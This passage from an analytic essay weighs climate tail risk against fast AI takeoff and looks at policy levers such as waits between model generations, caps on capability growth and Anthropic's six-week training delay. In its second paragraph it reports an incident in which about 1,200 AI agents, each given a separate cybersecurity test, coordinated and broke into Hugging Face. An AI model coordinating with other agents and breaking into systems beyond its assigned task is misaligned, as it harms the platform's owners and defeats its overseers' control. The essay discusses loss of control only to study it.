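Climate damage gets steeper as warming increases, while the loss of preparation time levels off as AI progress speeds up. At ten times today's pace, a decade of AI progress takes one year, so society loses nine years to prepare. At a hundred times the pace, it takes five weeks, but the additional loss is less than one year. An infinite average speed of AI progress would therefore not make the expected harm from lost preparation time infinite. For this kind of harm, the chance of a tenfold acceleration matters much more than the shape of the tail beyond it.

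People could also lose control of AI without a fast takeoff. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, given separate cybersecurity tests, coordinated and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. This happened at today's pace of progress, and investigators had time to study it. During a fast takeoff, several new generations of AI might arrive before anyone understood such an incident.

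The chance that fast AI progress ends badly depends on how carefully people train, test and restrict their models. For this reason, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". This makes the AI tail harder to compare with the climate tail, because the harm from a given speed of AI progress depends almost entirely on what people do with the time they have, while the harm from a given amount of warming depends only partly on how people adapt.

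### What policy can change

Cutting emissions reduces the extra heat that carbon dioxide traps but leaves f almost unchanged. In the linear formula, halving the added heat halves the eventual warming, whatever the value of f. The chance of extreme warming falls by much more than half. With the bell curve that matches the 2020 assessment, the chance of eventually passing 8°C is 14% if the added heat equals two doublings of carbon dioxide, but 0.2% if it equals one.

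Climate change is hard to reverse because much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries. Weitzman compared late cuts in emissions to steering an ocean liner away from an iceberg with an outboard motor. He also accepted that people would have more time to learn and adjust than in faster disasters, and that this could soften all his conclusions.

AI policy can weaken the feedback itself. While people still do part of the research, policy can keep f below 1 by limiting a, the weight of AI labour. The limit is 0.83 if r is 1.2, but only 0.28 if r is 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range. A law could hardly set this limit directly, because a is a weight in an equation and nobody can infer it from the share of code that AI writes. Ord suggests more practical restrictions, such as keeping meaningful human control, limiting how much capabilities may rise each month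 and pausing when AI reaches certain levels.

The generation time is easier to regulate. Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026) lists this principle as "A Speed Limit to Prevent Full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Such a wait matters most when development is fast. The proposal lengthens a six-month round of improvement by a third to a half, but even a 60-day wait triples a one-month round. In the earlier calculation with r = 1.2, lengthening rounds from one month to three reduces the first year's progress from 42 doublings of software to 24.

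But the wait doesn't limit how much each new model can improve on the last. Longer rounds mean larger jumps, which is one of Ord's four concerns. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase over a given period, which would address this. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

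A one-off delay has much less effect than a wait in every round. Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. These assessments are compatible because a delay may erase much of one company's lead while hardly slowing the field.

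Companies therefore have little reason to slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Amodei nevertheless opposes a general pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

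Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Four waits of 60 to 90 days would take 8 to 12 months and use up most or all of that lead if China didn't slow down too.
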